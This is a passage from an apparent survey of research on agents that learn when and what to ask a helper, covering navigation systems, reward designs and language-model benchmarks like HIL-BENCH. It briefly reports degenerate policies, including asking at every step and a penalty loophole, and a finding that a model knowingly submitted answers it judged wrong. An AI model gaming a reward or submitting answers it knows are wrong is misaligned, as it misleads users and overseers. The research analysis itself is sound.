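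Suppose the agent's distance from a mug over six steps is 12, 10, 9, 11, 10 and 13 metres. It counts as lost at 9 metres, the second time it is at 10 metres, and at 13 metres, because it never gets closer afterwards. At 11 metres it has begun to wander, but it doesn't count as lost because its next step brings it to 10. Any later progress is enough to avoid the label, even if the agent ends the episode further from the mug than it started.

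Nguyen and Daumé prove that, for this condition, the teacher always suggests the action that leads to progress under the current task policy, if such an action exists. If the record shows that the agent got closer, carrying on was good enough. If it didn't get closer, asking might have helped and could not have reduced progress. The argument for asking assumes that requests carry no penalty. At the collapsed tunnel in the earlier example, the teacher would label a robot's lack of progress "ask", and the robot would incur a penalty for advice that doesn't help.

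The first half also has a weakness. The agent follows its own help policy during these training episodes, so some of the recorded progress may have come from help it requested. The procedure, as Nguyen and Daumé describe it, doesn't distinguish this from progress the agent made alone. The label therefore doesn't quite measure unaided success, although their proof treats it as if it did.

The help policy learns to predict the reasons for a label as well as the label itself. Its training loss is

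−log π(a*) − (1/3) Σ [ρ log ρ̂ + (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ̂)],

where π(a*) is the probability that the help policy gives to the teacher's choice. The sum runs over the three conditions. For each one, ρ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ̂ is the agent's estimate of the probability that it holds. A separate term in the task policy's loss discourages moves that turned out to be mistakes at the same place earlier in the episode.

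The results below come from an appendix that Nguyen and Daumé recommend over their main tables. In the main tables, an agent's behaviour depended on which other tasks the software ran alongside it.

| When the agent asks | Known buildings: success | Requests | New buildings: success | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.2% | 0 | 8.1% | 0 |
| At random, with probability 0.2 | 78.4% | 4.1 | 36.0% | 6.6 |
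| After every five steps | 86.6% | 3.5 | 33.6% | 7.1 |
| When the learned help policy decides | 86.7% | 2.7 | 45.4% | 4.4 |

In known buildings, the learned policy made fewer requests than a policy that asked every five steps, but its success rate was almost the same. In new buildings, it made fewer requests and succeeded more often. The comparison is not entirely even, because Nguyen and Daumé halved the penalty on repeated mistakes for the other agents, whose training collapsed under the full penalty. But the learned policy reached a success rate of 41.9 per cent in new buildings even without the penalty, so the difference in penalties cannot explain the whole gap. More seriously, none of the alternatives used confidence to decide when to ask, so the experiment shows that the timing of requests matters but not that hindsight labels are better than a confidence threshold.

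The agent had more trouble understanding the helper's directions than knowing when to ask for them. When a shortest-path program carried out the directions instead, the success rate in new buildings rose from 45.4 to 79.0 per cent, with only 3.0 requests per task.

### The limits of copied labels

A help policy trained this way learns when to ask only from its labels. The researchers chose the 8-metre limit, the nine steps without movement and the entropy cut-offs that determine those labels. Nguyen and colleagues mention that other settings produced a teacher that succeeded more often but was harder to imitate, so the rules that make a teacher most successful are not necessarily the best ones for a student to copy.

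Some labels also depend on facts the student can't observe. In new buildings, HANNA's agent was right 77 per cent of the time when it predicted that it was lost, but it recognized fewer than half of the cases when it was lost. An agent with a camera and no map often can't tell that it has gone the wrong way.

HANNA also had the problem of too few mistakes. Nguyen and Daumé trained a version that did not predict the reasons for its labels. On their validation tasks, it succeeded less often than the full version in known buildings (69.5 per cent against 86.1). In new buildings it did about equally well (45.7 per cent against 45.4), but made 8.1 requests per task instead of 4.5. They attribute this to a worse navigator leaving more examples of needing help for the help policy to learn from. Improving the task policy can therefore leave the help policy with too few examples, and the two have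 to train together without either making the other's data worse.

Neither method includes a penalty for requests in its training objective. The budget in the 2018 system stops the agent from asking too often, but the rules don't account for whether a request would be more useful later. HANNA's rule against asking twice in one place only reduces repetition. If an operator's time became twice as expensive, the designer would have to guess at new thresholds, relabel the episodes and retrain the agent.

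### A price in place of labels

*Just Ask* (Chi et al., 2019) dropped the labels for when to ask. Its agent follows written directions through the same type of building and learns by reinforcement learning when to use an ask action. A simulated user answers each question with the next move on the shortest path. The agent receives a reward of 2 for stopping within three metres of the target and −2 otherwise, with a penalty for each question. Further reward terms favour getting closer to the target and staying near the intended route. Without the route term, the agent asked at every step.

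Chi and colleagues compared this agent with one that asked a question whenever the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely moves fell below a fixed threshold. In new buildings, the learned policy with a query cost of 0.1 succeeded in 73.2 per cent of episodes and asked 1.92 questions on average. The fixed rule, at one threshold, succeeded in 75.6 per cent with 1.68 questions. In known buildings, the learned policy did slightly better, succeeding in 79.0 per cent of episodes with 1.25 questions, while the fixed rule at a slightly lower threshold succeeded in 75.9 per cent with 1.34. On this evidence, the learned policy had no general advantage when the answers were always correct.

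When the simulated user made mistakes with a probability of 0.4, the learned policy still succeeded in 72.2 per cent of episodes in new buildings, but it asked an average of 4.44 questions per episode. A threshold agent's success rate fell from 80.7 per cent with perfect answers to 56.2 per cent, and it still asked about two questions. Chi and colleagues prefer the learned behaviour, but an operator might not if they mind answering more than twice as many questions. Later work used hierarchical reinforcement learning to let an agent choose what to ask for as well as when.

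### Navigation since 2025

Recent systems ask more specific questions. *SAIN* (2026) describes the 2018 system and Just Ask as providing mainly low-level guidance (a subgoal or next action). Newer agents often have to identify one particular cup or chair among several, and a description of the object may help more than an instruction to turn left. In *Ask to Evolve* (2026), the agent can ask for clarification, guidance or help with an obstacle, and the same loop controls both its requests and its movement.

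Researchers still use hand-written rules to produce labels after this change, and the rules now determine how a question is worded as well as when to ask it. *GG-Nav* (2026) trains a navigation model on questions that a program fills in from templates. The program tracks which candidate objects the agent has seen and which ones earlier answers have ruled out, and another program answers from the simulator's record of the true target. The dataset has 118,309 question-answer pairs from 50,855 episodes, about 40,000 of which are in the final training data.

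*Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) prompts a general-purpose multimodal model, without a teacher or any training, to choose at each step whether to ask, move or stop. The prompt includes the penalties for four kinds of question, from 0.103 for confirming that an object is the target to 0.240 for asking about the route. A simulated helper answers the questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave an existing navigation agent, GTA, the same penalties and a limit on questions, it asked 3.44 questions per task instead of 8.25, and its success rate fell only from 26.7 to 26.0 per cent.

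These penalties reflect how informative an answer is, as estimated from collections of navigation instructions, rather than how long a person needs to give it. A successful episode scores exp(−Σw), where Σw is the sum of the penalties for all its questions, and a failed one scores 0. Zhao and colleagues' agent succeeded in 35.3 per cent of tasks with questions and 20.0 per cent without, although the version without questions received a full description of the target at the start. They report weighted scores of 21.4 and 14.2. By their formula, however, an agent that asks no questions incurs no penalty, so the second score should equal its success rate of 20.0. That reduces the advantage of asking from 7.2 points to 1.4. If stopping within 3 metres counts as success instead of 1.5, the agent that never asks scores higher, at 49.2 against 40.8.

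## Learning to ask from reward with a simulated helper

The agent in Just Ask learned to move and to ask as parts of one policy. An alternative is to freeze the task policy, so it no longer changes, and train a separate help policy by trial and error. Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Ask4Help* because adding an ask action to an existing agent means retraining the whole agent and adjusting its reward to prevent degenerate behaviour. A separate help policy can be small and works with a task policy that someone else has trained.

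Singh and colleagues trained their help policy for 15 million steps, using a program as the helper. If the agent asked for help at one step in ten, a person answering one request per second would need more than 400 hours to respond to them all. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by learning from records of past missions, and other researchers train help policies without any helper.

### One training episode

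In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) trained a help policy for a robot that has to reach a given point in a simulated building. The robot receives the distance and direction to the goal but not the route. Its task policy is a pretrained navigator that chooses between turning left, turning right, moving forward and stopping. The helper is a shortest-path planner.

Each step of an episode goes as follows.

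1. The navigator's image encoder turns the camera picture into a list of numbers. The help policy receives these numbers and the distance and direction of the goal.
2. The help policy gives one probability to asking and one to acting alone, and the software draws one of the two.
3. If the draw is to act alone, the navigator picks the move. If it is to ask, the planner does.
4. The help policy receives a reward for progress and a larger one for reaching the goal, minus a penalty if it asked.
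5. After a batch of steps, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization makes choices more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less. It limits how far one update can move the policy, and it leaves the navigator alone.

The help policy has to learn when to ask by asking at some steps and not at others, over 250,000 steps (about 1,500 episodes).

### A penalty with an odd term

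The penalty for asking at step t is

λ_h × (1 − c_t) × h_t / (h_t + a_t).

Here λ_h is a weight that the designer sets, c_t is a measure of confidence, h_t is the number of steps taken by the helper so far and a_t the number taken by the navigator. The last factor is therefore the helper's share of the episode. These are some values for λ_h = 0.5, counting the present step in the share:

| Situation | Probability of asking | c_t | Helper's share | Penalty |
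|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks at the very first step | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.400 |
| Asks for the first time at step 50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Asks after frequent help | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| The same, but almost sure to ask | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

Igbinedion and Karaman define confidence as the gap between the help policy's two probabilities, c_t = |P(ask) − P(act)|. The formula penalizes asking more when c_t is low, so the penalty falls mainly on requests where the help policy was almost as likely to act without help. If c_t instead measured how sure the navigator was of its next move, the penalty would discourage requests when the robot was lost.

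Under that reading the formula is less odd, but it still penalizes help most when the gap is small, which Igbinedion and Karaman treat as a sign that help would benefit the robot. It also has a loophole, because a help policy that asked at every step with complete certainty would have c_t = 1 and incur no penalty.

The trained policies did not end up there, probably because the two probabilities are nearly equal early in training, so requests carry almost the full penalty and the updates push the policy away from asking. The algorithm treats the penalty as a fixed number for that step, so it cannot directly learn that greater certainty would have reduced it.

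The progress term also seems to contain a misprint. It sums d_t − d_{t−1}, where d_t is the distance to the goal, and this difference is positive when the robot moves away. The navigator's own reward uses d_{t−1} − d_t.

Igbinedion and Karaman tested three weights in buildings that neither policy had seen in training, again with the planner as helper.

| Penalty weight λ_h | Success | Helper's share |
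|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% | 71.4% |
| 0.5 | 90.6% | 30.0% |
| 1.0 | 62.2% | 12.6% |
| Navigator alone | 52.3% | 0% |

The middle weight seems to give the best trade-off between success and help. Raising help from 30 to 71 per cent of steps adds only five points of success, while cutting it to 13 per cent loses 28. However, the only baseline is the navigator alone, so the results show that help from a planner is useful, but not that the policy asks for it at the right moments. Testing that would require a comparison with an agent that asks at random on 30 per cent of its steps.

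The same system also ran in a simulation of a university building, where no planner was available and one person who knew the building took over by joystick. The robot reached the goal in 13 of 14 episodes with the person steering 23 per cent of the time, and in one of the 14 by itself.

### Letting the user choose the trade-off

Ask4Help has stronger baselines and a simpler penalty. Its main task is to find an object of a given type, such as an apple, in a simulated home. The help policy takes the internal memory of a frozen navigation agent as input and decides at each step whether the agent or a shortest-path planner moves next. The penalty is 10 points for a failed episode, 1 for the first request, and 0.01 for each helped step.

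This penalizes the agent heavily for interrupting someone and only slightly for each further step of help. The penalty is 1.01 points for one helped step and 1.40 for forty. Singh and colleagues reason that once a person has responded, giving two actions is hardly more trouble than giving one.

In one test, the trained agent used an average of 17 helped steps per episode, which would reduce its reward by 1.17 points. Ignoring discounting, the rule from the Bellman equation implies that this much help is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 11.7 percentage points. If the penalty for failure were 30 points, a gain of 3.9 percentage points would be enough. If it were only 1 point, asking would never be worthwhile, because the penalty for the first helped step alone is more than 1 point.

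Users will disagree about how bad a failure is, and retraining for each of them would be slow. Singh and colleagues therefore trained one policy on thirty failure penalties, from 1 to 30. Each training episode used one penalty, chosen at random, and the policy received a code for it as an extra input. After training, a user who wants fewer interruptions can select the code for a low penalty, and the same policy will ask for help less often.

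The navigation agent learned from 75 per cent of the training scenes and the help policy from the rest. This split should reduce the shortage of mistakes that affected HANNA, since the agent can't have memorized the help policy's scenes.

In homes it had never seen, the agent alone succeeded in 52 per cent of episodes. It succeeded in 86 per cent when the planner took about 12 per cent of the steps, and in more than 92 per cent when the planner took 17 per cent. The timing of help also mattered. An agent that got help at random steps needed help on 41 per cent of them to succeed in more than 90 per cent of episodes. Another baseline ran the agent for a fixed number of steps and then the planner for a fixed number. Its best version succeeded in 82.3 per cent of episodes, but it used up to 40 helped steps instead of 17. The learned policy also did better than a fixed confidence threshold at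 every level of help. When the planner was available for only 20 steps per episode, the learned policy succeeded in 70 per cent of episodes and the threshold in 61 per cent.

A second task was to put moved objects in a room back in their places, with a hand-written program as helper. The agent alone succeeded in 6.9 per cent of episodes and the helper alone in 92.8 per cent. Together they succeeded in 90.4 per cent, with the helper taking 39 per cent of the steps. Much of that success came from the helper, because the agent was so weak. On the navigation task, Singh and colleagues also replaced the agent with one that moved at random, and the help policy learned to ask at 99 per cent of steps. Constant asking is sensible when the task policy is useless, so it isn't always a sign that training went wrong.

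Because the agent is frozen, it learns nothing from the help and may ask again in exactly the same situation, which a user would soon notice.

### Learning what to ask for

The planner in these systems always gives the same kind of help. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) trained a help policy that also chooses what to request. Their agent looks for objects in simulated houses and perceives each place as a list of features, such as the name of the room and the objects nearby. They trained the task policy on detailed lists, then froze it and gave it lists without rare objects or the name of the current room, to imitate a robot whose perception gets worse outside the laboratory.

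At each step, the help policy can request a fuller description of the current location or of the goal, or request a subgoal. It can also let the task policy move or declare the goal reached. A simulated helper with access to the map answers the requests. For a subgoal, it describes a place roughly halfway along the shortest path, up to a maximum distance.

The method is hierarchical because the agent keeps its goals in a stack. If it is looking for a mug and receives "the statue in the hallway" as a subgoal, the statue goes above the mug in the stack and the task policy heads for the statue. When the help policy marks the statue as reached, the software removes it from the stack and the agent returns to looking for the mug. In the main experiments, the stack held two goals, and every request and every move carried a penalty of 0.01. At the end, the agent also received a penalty equal to the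 length of the shortest path remaining to the goal.

| How the agent asks | Known house, new starting room | Known house, new type of object | New house | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% | 0 |
| For descriptions of the goal and of every location | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% | 12.0 |
| As often as the learned policy, but at random moments | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 4.7 |
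| When and what the learned policy decides | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% | 4.8 |

The baseline in the third row is a demanding comparison because it makes almost the same number of each kind of request as the learned policy and differs mainly in when it makes them. The learned policy beat it by seven to ten points. In known houses, however, requesting every description worked better than the learned policy, though it required twelve answers from the operator instead of five.

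In new houses the agent needed subgoals, which it tended to request in the middle of an episode, after trying and failing to reach the main goal. Even with this help, it succeeded only 19.8 per cent of the time. With a task policy that reached every subgoal, the success rate was 92.6 per cent, so the agent's main weakness was again in using help rather than asking for it.

A stack of three goals let the agent request subgoals of subgoals. On the validation tasks, this raised the success rate in new houses from 21.6 to 33.5 per cent but lowered it from 86.9 to 83.2 per cent for new starting rooms. Subgoal requests rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per task. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé conclude that the value of asking for subgoals was overestimated during training.

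Other researchers fix the question and train the agent only on when to ask it. In *Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the agent can ask whether the object it is looking for is in view, and a simulated teacher marks the object's place in the image.

### Asking when stuck

A robot arm that has pushed a mug off the table can't continue until someone puts it back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognize such irreversible states, avoid them where possible, and call for a reset when they enter one. Here the help serves training, and the task policy keeps learning throughout. All the experiments took place in simulation, where the environment supplied the resets and labels that a human supervisor would give.

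A classifier estimates the probability that the present state is reversible, and the agent asks for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. This is a fixed threshold on a learned score, and requests have no query cost. The reward enters through the task policy instead. Any action that leads to an irreversible state gets the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task, ε is a small extra penalty and γ is the discount factor. This is the total for receiving slightly less than the worst reward for ever. If R_min is 0, ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, it comes to −100.

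The classifier needs labels, but labelling every state would take more of a person's time than the resets do. Xie and colleagues observed that every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find where the change occurs. The supervisor judges the middle state of the record, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeats this until the first irreversible state is found. A record of 1,000 steps takes about ten judgements.

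On two manipulation tasks, the agents needed 80 and 124 resets over training, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets and fewer than 9,000 reversibility labels. A version that received a label at every step needed about as many resets but used three million labels. If the agent first gets stuck late in training, the classifier may misclassify the new state as reversible, and the agent may then continue for a long time without asking for help.

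*TimelyDAgger* (2026) also uses help to improve a robot's policy, but it separates the decision whether to call an expert from the decision when to hand over control. After the handover, the expert finishes the episode, and the expert's actions become training data. The method compares handover times by holding the number of expert actions fixed and measuring how often the robot succeeds after further training. The best handover time for training may differ from the best time for rescuing the current episode.

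### Prices that are too high or too low

A help policy trained with too high a penalty for asking stops asking. Chi and colleagues raised the penalty in steps from 0.1 to 0.5. In new buildings, their agent asked its simulated user almost two questions per episode when the penalty was 0.1, 0.85 when it was 0.4, and 0.15 when it was 0.5. At the highest penalty, its success rate was 49.4 per cent, close to the 47.1 per cent of an agent that could not ask. When Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé set the penalty to 0.5, it applied equally to moves and requests, so their agent declared itself finished at the first step and failed every task.

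When the penalty for asking is too small, the agent relies too much on the helper, as Igbinedion and Karaman's policy did when requests carried no penalty. A small penalty per query doesn't always prevent this; the Just Ask agent also needed its route term.

Several designs change the penalty for asking as the agent asks more. The agent in *CAVEN* (2023), which navigates towards a sound, gets a penalty that grows linearly until it has received a set number of instructions and then approaches −0.6 exponentially. *EAPO* (2025) instead makes help scarcer as training goes on. At training step s, the expert's answer reaches the model with probability 1/s, which is 1% at step 100. This suits a model that should eventually work without help, but an agent that will always have an operator might learn to ask too little. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) applies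 reinforcement learning to embodied agents built on language models, whose rewards for questions raise further problems.

Min and colleagues avoid most of the retraining by testing different penalties for asking for help on their table of recorded transitions. They argue that jointly searching over rewards and policies with deep reinforcement learning can be impractical, because each candidate reward requires a new training run with many more interventions.

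### Finding out which request helped

Even with the right penalty for asking, a reward that comes only at the end gives the agent little information about which requests were useful. An Ask4Help episode has on average 17 helped steps and 157 unaided ones, but only one outcome. If the agent finds the apple, the update credits the request that got it out of the wrong room along with any that changed nothing. The agent can learn the difference only over many episodes, and only if some succeed and others fail. In the room-tidying task, the agent failed about 93 per cent of the time without help, and Singh and colleagues found the penalty for failure insufficient for training. They replaced it with the task's own reward for rearranging objects.

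Adding intermediate rewards is called reward shaping, and it risks changing what the best policy is. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé used a form that doesn't. Let Φ be the cost the agent would pay for stopping where it is, which is its distance from its current goal. They add to the cost of each step

Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step).

Suppose the agent is 8 metres from the goal, moves 2 metres closer and then gives up. Without shaping, the penalty is 0.01 for the move plus 6 for the remaining distance, or 6.01 in total. With shaping, the penalty for the move is 0.01 + 6 − 8 = −1.99, which amounts to an immediate reward of 1.99. The penalty for giving up is 6 + 0 − 6 = 0, because Φ is zero after the episode ends. The total is −1.99, which is 8 less than without shaping. Shaping lowers the total penalty by the agent's starting distance whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays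 the same.

Subgoals complicate this because Φ measures the distance to the current goal. If the main goal is 8 metres away and the agent requests a subgoal 4 metres away, it immediately gains 4, which it loses when it returns to the main goal. The total is still correct, but an agent that underestimates the later loss will overvalue subgoals. This may have contributed to the excess requests with the larger stack.

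The route term that Chi and colleagues added is a different kind of shaping. It penalizes the agent at every step for its distance from the intended route, and these penalties do not cancel over the episode, so the term can change which policy is best. Chi and colleagues wanted this effect because the shortest path to the target is not always the one in the instructions.

### When the helper changes

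An agent trained with a planner that never errs may benefit less from asking for help later, when its helper can make mistakes. Singh and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the planner's moves with random ones after training. Over 131 episodes, the agent succeeded in 87.7 per cent with the intact planner, 80.2 per cent when 40 per cent of the planner's moves were random, and 61.8 per cent when 80 per cent were. It succeeded in 55.7 per cent without help. When eleven people from the researchers' organization each helped in 10 to 15 of these episodes, it succeeded in 81.6 per cent.

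A wrong turn in a house is usually easy to undo, which may explain much of this tolerance. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared methods that let a reinforcement-learning agent consult an existing controller, on control tasks that included a system of tanks and a glass furnace. No method was best in every case. Methods that let the controller take over during training collapsed when it was less well tuned at deployment than in training.

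## Language-model agents trained to ask

In an example from Li, Wu and Meng's *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asked a language model for the operating loss carryforward in a company's accounts, but the table gave one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. An untrained model with instructions to ask requested "more context", got its own question back in other words, and gave a wrong figure. A model trained to ask found out which period the user meant and answered correctly. GPT-4o, another language model, played the user in both cases.

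In most of the navigation experiments, the agent only had to signal for help. A language model has to write its question, and the reply depends on the wording, so the agent must choose what to ask as well as when. In the Bellman equation, the single ask action becomes a separate action for every question q that the agent might write:

V_ask(s) = max_q { −r + γ Σ_o P(o | s, q) V(s, q, o) }

Here o is the helper's reply, and V(s, q, o) is the value of continuing with the question and reply added to the conversation. If the reply adds nothing new, the agent gains nothing and still incurs the query cost r. A question is therefore worth asking only if the agent is missing information and the wording gets the helper to provide it.

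### Handing over single steps

*Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ReHAC, an early system for language-model agents. Its trained help policy assigns each step of a task either to the agent or to a person, who then chooses the action without receiving a written question. GPT-3.5 carried out the agent's steps, and a separate model, LLaMA-2, was the help policy. The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. At each step, the agent or person can search for a page, look up a keyword or give the final answer.

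The reward for choice a in state s is

R(s, a) = T(s, a) − λC(s, a),

where T is the expected task score after that choice, C is the number of human interventions after it, and λ is the query cost. Apart from the letters, this is the S − rM of the Bellman analysis. Feng and colleagues trained the policy offline, on records of people and agents working together.

In one set of HotpotQA tests with human helpers, ReHAC earned a higher reward than assigning steps at random or prompting the agent to decide for itself. It used about 30 per cent more human interventions than the prompted agent at λ = 0.06, and about 20 per cent fewer at λ = 0.1. Policies trained with GPT-4 as a simulated helper also worked with real people. At two values of λ they did better than policies trained on human records, perhaps because people's answers vary more than GPT-4's.

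GPT-4 gave the help in the remaining experiments, and its use varied widely between tasks at the same help penalty, λ = 0.08. On HotpotQA, the helper took 51 per cent of the steps, and the task score was 46.9 out of 100, or 31.4 after subtracting the penalty to give the reward. On InterCode, where the agent writes database queries and can see the results, the helper took only 4 per cent of the steps, with a task score of 62.0 and a reward of 60.1. The gaps between score and reward imply about 1.9 helped steps per HotpotQA question and 0.24 per database task.

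Feng and colleagues also trained a help policy by imitation. On HotpotQA, it earned high rewards on the training questions but low rewards on new ones, while the policy trained by reinforcement learning generalized better. They did not compare either policy with a fixed confidence threshold.

### Finding what is missing

An agent can let a person take over a step without knowing what information it lacks, but it needs to know this to write a useful question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, built a benchmark around this skill in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026). They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and removed information the agent needs or made it vague. Half of the 300 tasks involve changing real software, and the other half involve writing a database query in SQL.

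The tasks contain 1,131 gaps, three to five in each. Of these, 42 per cent are missing facts, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" gives no time limit. Ambiguous phrases, such as "countries in the Middle East", make up 36 per cent, and 22 per cent are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. Without the ability to ask, the reference models could pass a task at most 5 per cent of the time.

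The helper is a program called ask_human. When the agent sends it a question, a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares the question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that touches on several gaps gets the answer to only one. Measured against human labels, the model's judgements had 97 per cent precision and 91 per cent recall.

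Agents can find many gaps only after they start work. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about successfully, and

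Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If no two questions target the same gap, this simplifies to 2h/(n + k) for h hits, n questions and k gaps. An agent that needs 50 questions to find four gaps out of five scores 8/55, or 14.5 per cent. Asking one more question raises the expected score if its chance of a hit is more than half the current score. That chance must exceed 10 per cent when the score is 20 per cent, and 40 per cent when the score is 80 per cent.

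The results below count a task as passed if the model solved it in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Tasks | Passed, full information | Passed, had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
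| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

The GPT models asked too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per SQL task, although the tasks had four gaps on average. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions on the same tasks, and about a third of them addressed a gap. Claude averaged about 4.5 questions per task on both SQL and software, but its questions addressed a gap half as often on software as on SQL.

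The benchmark's design accounts for much of the fall in Claude's SQL pass rate from 90.7 to 39.3 per cent, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. If Claude found each of four gaps with an independent probability of 0.61, it would find all four in about 14 per cent of attempts, and would have a 36 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. In real work, an agent that filled three of the four gaps might still produce something a person could correct.

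Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify the failures. They conclude that Claude detects uncertainty but doesn't act on it, because it sometimes recognized in its reasoning that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. This evidence is thin, since on SQL tasks with the ask tool available it consists of eight of 20 failures of one type.

Their leaderboard also has scores for later models. When it had to ask, GPT-5.5 passed 32 per cent of the software tasks, up from 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.4, and 27 per cent of the SQL tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15 per cent of the software tasks and 39 per cent of the SQL tasks. On SQL, GPT-5.5 had the higher Ask-F1 (59 against 51) but passed fewer tasks than Opus 4.7, which had the higher recall (63 per cent against 52). Missing a gap fails the task, while a wasted question only lowers Ask-F1. Both companies have since released newer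 models, so these scores don't measure the current best.

### Training on hits and misses

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new gap and −0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated an earlier one. At the end of the episode, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

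Suppose a question has probability p of hitting a gap. The step reward alone favours asking when

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0,

which means p > 0.25. The final reward lowers this cut-off because every hit also adds to coverage. In a task with four gaps, a hit is worth another 0.25, so asking pays when 0.55p > 0.1(1 − p), or p > 0.15. The price of a useless question is therefore fairly low, which suits models that ask too little.

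This reward does not depend on whether the finished code works. If a task has four gaps, an agent that finds all of them without a wasted question earns 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, even if its SQL query then fails. The training relies on the benchmark's design, in which the model must fill the gaps to pass and can usually do the rest of the task.

One model was trained on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, with 30 tasks in each domain held out for testing. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose on the held-out tasks. Each model also asked better questions in the other domain, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues plot the improvements without listing the figures. With 30 tasks, one extra success raises the pass rate by 3.3 points, and a pass rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so only a large gain would be distinguishable from chance.

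The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than habits specific to one domain. The transfer between domains supports part of this, since SQL questions would be useless in a software task. But every task in both domains has at least three gaps, so a model could improve in either domain by carrying over a general habit of asking several specific questions per task. The rise in precision suggests that the model learned more than that, but the experiment includes no complete tasks, which would require no questions.

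Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, push harder towards asking. Their benchmark, AskBench, takes ordinary exam-style questions and either removes details or inserts false claims. A language model plays the user and also judges the conversation. On a turn meant for gathering information, the agent receives

- −2 for giving its final answer,
- −0.8 for a question that addresses none of the problems,
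- 0.8 for one that addresses some of them, and
- 1 for one that addresses all of them.

On the last turn, the agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for still asking. An early answer brings a larger penalty than even a question that is certain to miss, so the agent should never answer on an information-gathering turn. This is reasonable when every query is flawed, but an agent trained only on such queries might also question users who had supplied everything it needed.

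### When help may not be needed

In *PACT* (2026), by He, Li and colleagues, a household robot assists a simulated person over five to nine days. Each hour it watches the start of an activity and must work out what else the person needs. It can often guess correctly without asking. Before acting, it can ask about the person's general intention, such as preparing a meal, and then about the specific task. A daily budget limits its questions. A language model generates the person's behaviour from a written profile, and the simulator supplies the true intention or task whenever the robot asks.

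The reinforcement-learned version gets one of four rewards for each decision, where c is the query cost:

| Robot's choice | Its own guess is right | Its own guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 1 | −1 |
| Ask | −c | 1 − c |

Let p be the probability that the guess is wrong, so that help is needed. Acting alone is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average. Asking is worth p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c. The robot should ask when p − c > 1 − 2p, which rearranges to

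p > (1 + c)/3.

At c = 0.2, it should ask when its guess has more than a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

Surprisingly, under this formula the robot should act alone unless p is above one third, even if questions carry no penalty (c = 0). After an unnecessary question the robot still knows what the person needs, but it loses the point it would have earned for acting correctly alone. An unnecessary question therefore lowers its reward by 1 + c instead of c. If the robot kept that point, asking would earn 1 − c whether or not its guess was right, and the robot should ask when p > c/2. At c = 0.2 the cut-off would then be 10 per cent. A designer who sets c to match the value of a person's time would get a robot that asks much less often than intended.

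He and colleagues compared this version with two others that learn from labels. After each step, a judge checks the robot's guess against the person's true needs and labels the step "ask" if the guess was not good enough. The supervised version learns to predict this label. If it outputs the more likely label, it asks whenever p, the probability of "ask", is above one half, regardless of the penalty for asking.

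The other version uses a method called learning to defer, which adds costs to the labels. Its loss is

c_err × e × P(no ask) + c_ask × P(ask),

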